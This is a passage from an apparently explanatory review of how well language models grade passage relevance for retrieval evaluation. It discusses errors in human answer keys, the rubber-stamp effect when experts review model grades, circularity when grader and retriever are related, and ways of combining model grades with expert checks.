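Benescu and de Jong then turned reasoning on and compared GPT-5.1's grades with the human ones. The average human grade was 0.79, while GPT-5.1's was 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. To check whether reasoning had simply made the model more generous, they read the 94 passages that the human assessors had graded 0 and the reasoning model had graded 3. They decided that the assessors had been wrong about 89 of them. For example, one query asked how McDonald's McDouble differs from its double cheeseburger. The passage explained that one has a single slice of cheese instead of two, but the assessor had marked it irrelevant.

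If they are right, the answer key penalises a grader for recognising relevant passages that a person missed. The 94 passages are only about 1% of the pairs, but they average two per query, and a model that gives them the top grade will rank them near the top, where nDCG is most sensitive. Errors in the key could hide a real improvement in ranking. Benescu and de Jong did not report rerunning the ranking test with corrected grades, so their results don't show that ranking improved.

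Their count of 89 is also uncertain, because they knew the model had given each of these passages a 3 and did not have independent experts regrade them. Some of their examples are doubtful. For a query about the life cycle of a flea, they agree with the model's grade for a passage about adults that live for 7 to 10 days and lay eggs in moist soil. The printed extract doesn't name the insect, and fleas normally lay their eggs on an animal. The passage may be a distractor that misled both the model and the researchers. They acknowledge that their results are suggestive and propose that trained annotators decide which grades are correct.

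The same explanation is less convincing for NormasTCU. A single assessor can easily overlook a relevant passage, but several auditors who know the collection are much less likely to independently make the same mistake on a large share of 360 pairs. Disagreement with several experts who agree is therefore much stronger evidence against a model than disagreement with one person's grade.

### Two traps in checking a grader

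When experts review a model's grades to save time, instead of grading from scratch, they tend to accept the grades they see. For JurisTCU, an earlier collection from the same Brazilian court, an expert reviewed the model's grades and agreed with all of them. Fernandes and colleagues report that JurisTCU's creators attributed this partly to confirmation bias, since reviewers tend to object only to glaring errors. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this tendency the "rubber-stamp effect".

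*Cultural Analytics for Good* (Datta, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly high figure for a collection of nineteenth-century British books. GPT-5 mini graded the passages on a five-point scale, and experts verified 40% of the grades, with nearly 100% agreement. The same model reached only fair to moderate agreement with the Brazilian auditors, who had graded independently. The collections and tasks differ, so bias from reviewing the model's grades may not explain the whole gap. Still, near-perfect agreement is suspicious because experts grading separately rarely agree that well with each other. Experts should enter their own grades before they see the model's, and a third expert should settle disagreements without knowing which grade came from the model.

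The other risk comes from using a grader related to the retriever. If the same model reranks the passages and grades them, it may accept Country B's act for the same reason in both steps, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation, or combining votes from several models and excluding any related to the system under test. Neither method guarantees independence, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

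### Combining models with expert grades

Some designs use a small number of expert grades to train or correct a model. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate classifier for each query. Each classifier consists of monoT5, a small ranking model, and a set of added weights trained on between 64 and 256 of one assessor's grades for that query. The classifier learns what that assessor counts as relevant and then grades the remaining passages.

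On a 2020 TREC collection, these classifiers agreed with the human grades much better than prompted language models did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88 compared with 0.32 to 0.58. These figures may overstate the classifiers' agreement, because the collection has only about 211 graded passages per query on average, and the largest training sets must have used most or all of the grades for many queries. Tests on passages kept out of training are more informative. In such tests on an older collection, whose text differs from what monoT5 was trained on, precision averaged about 0.70 to 0.75 with up to 256 training grades, so the assessor had rejected at least a quarter of the passages that the classifiers accepted.

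A classifier of this kind works for only one query and reproduces its assessor's mistakes. Using it inside the retriever would also make the evaluation circular. Gienapp and colleagues recommend grading 100 to 200 documents per query, which is impractical for a tool that receives new questions every day. That effort could be worthwhile for a question that an organisation asks thousands of times, such as whether a message contains medical advice.

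Another approach divides the work by difficulty. Saha and colleagues describe a method that uses a few human grades to estimate confidence in a model's grades, then sends the uncertain ones to people. Mohtadi and Demartini suggest sending people the kinds of queries on which models and assessors tend to disagree. Both save expert time, but a distractor that the model grades wrongly with high confidence would never reach an expert unless people also checked some of the high-confidence grades.

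A random check of this kind can also correct a model's overall results. Suppose a model accepts 60% of a tool's retrieved passages. Experts independently grade random samples of the accepted and rejected passages, and find that 50% of the accepted ones and 5% of the rejected ones are relevant. The estimated precision is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%, instead of the 60% the model reported. This corrects the average but doesn't show which of the ungraded accepted passages are irrelevant, so an expert still has to read any passage that would decide a case.
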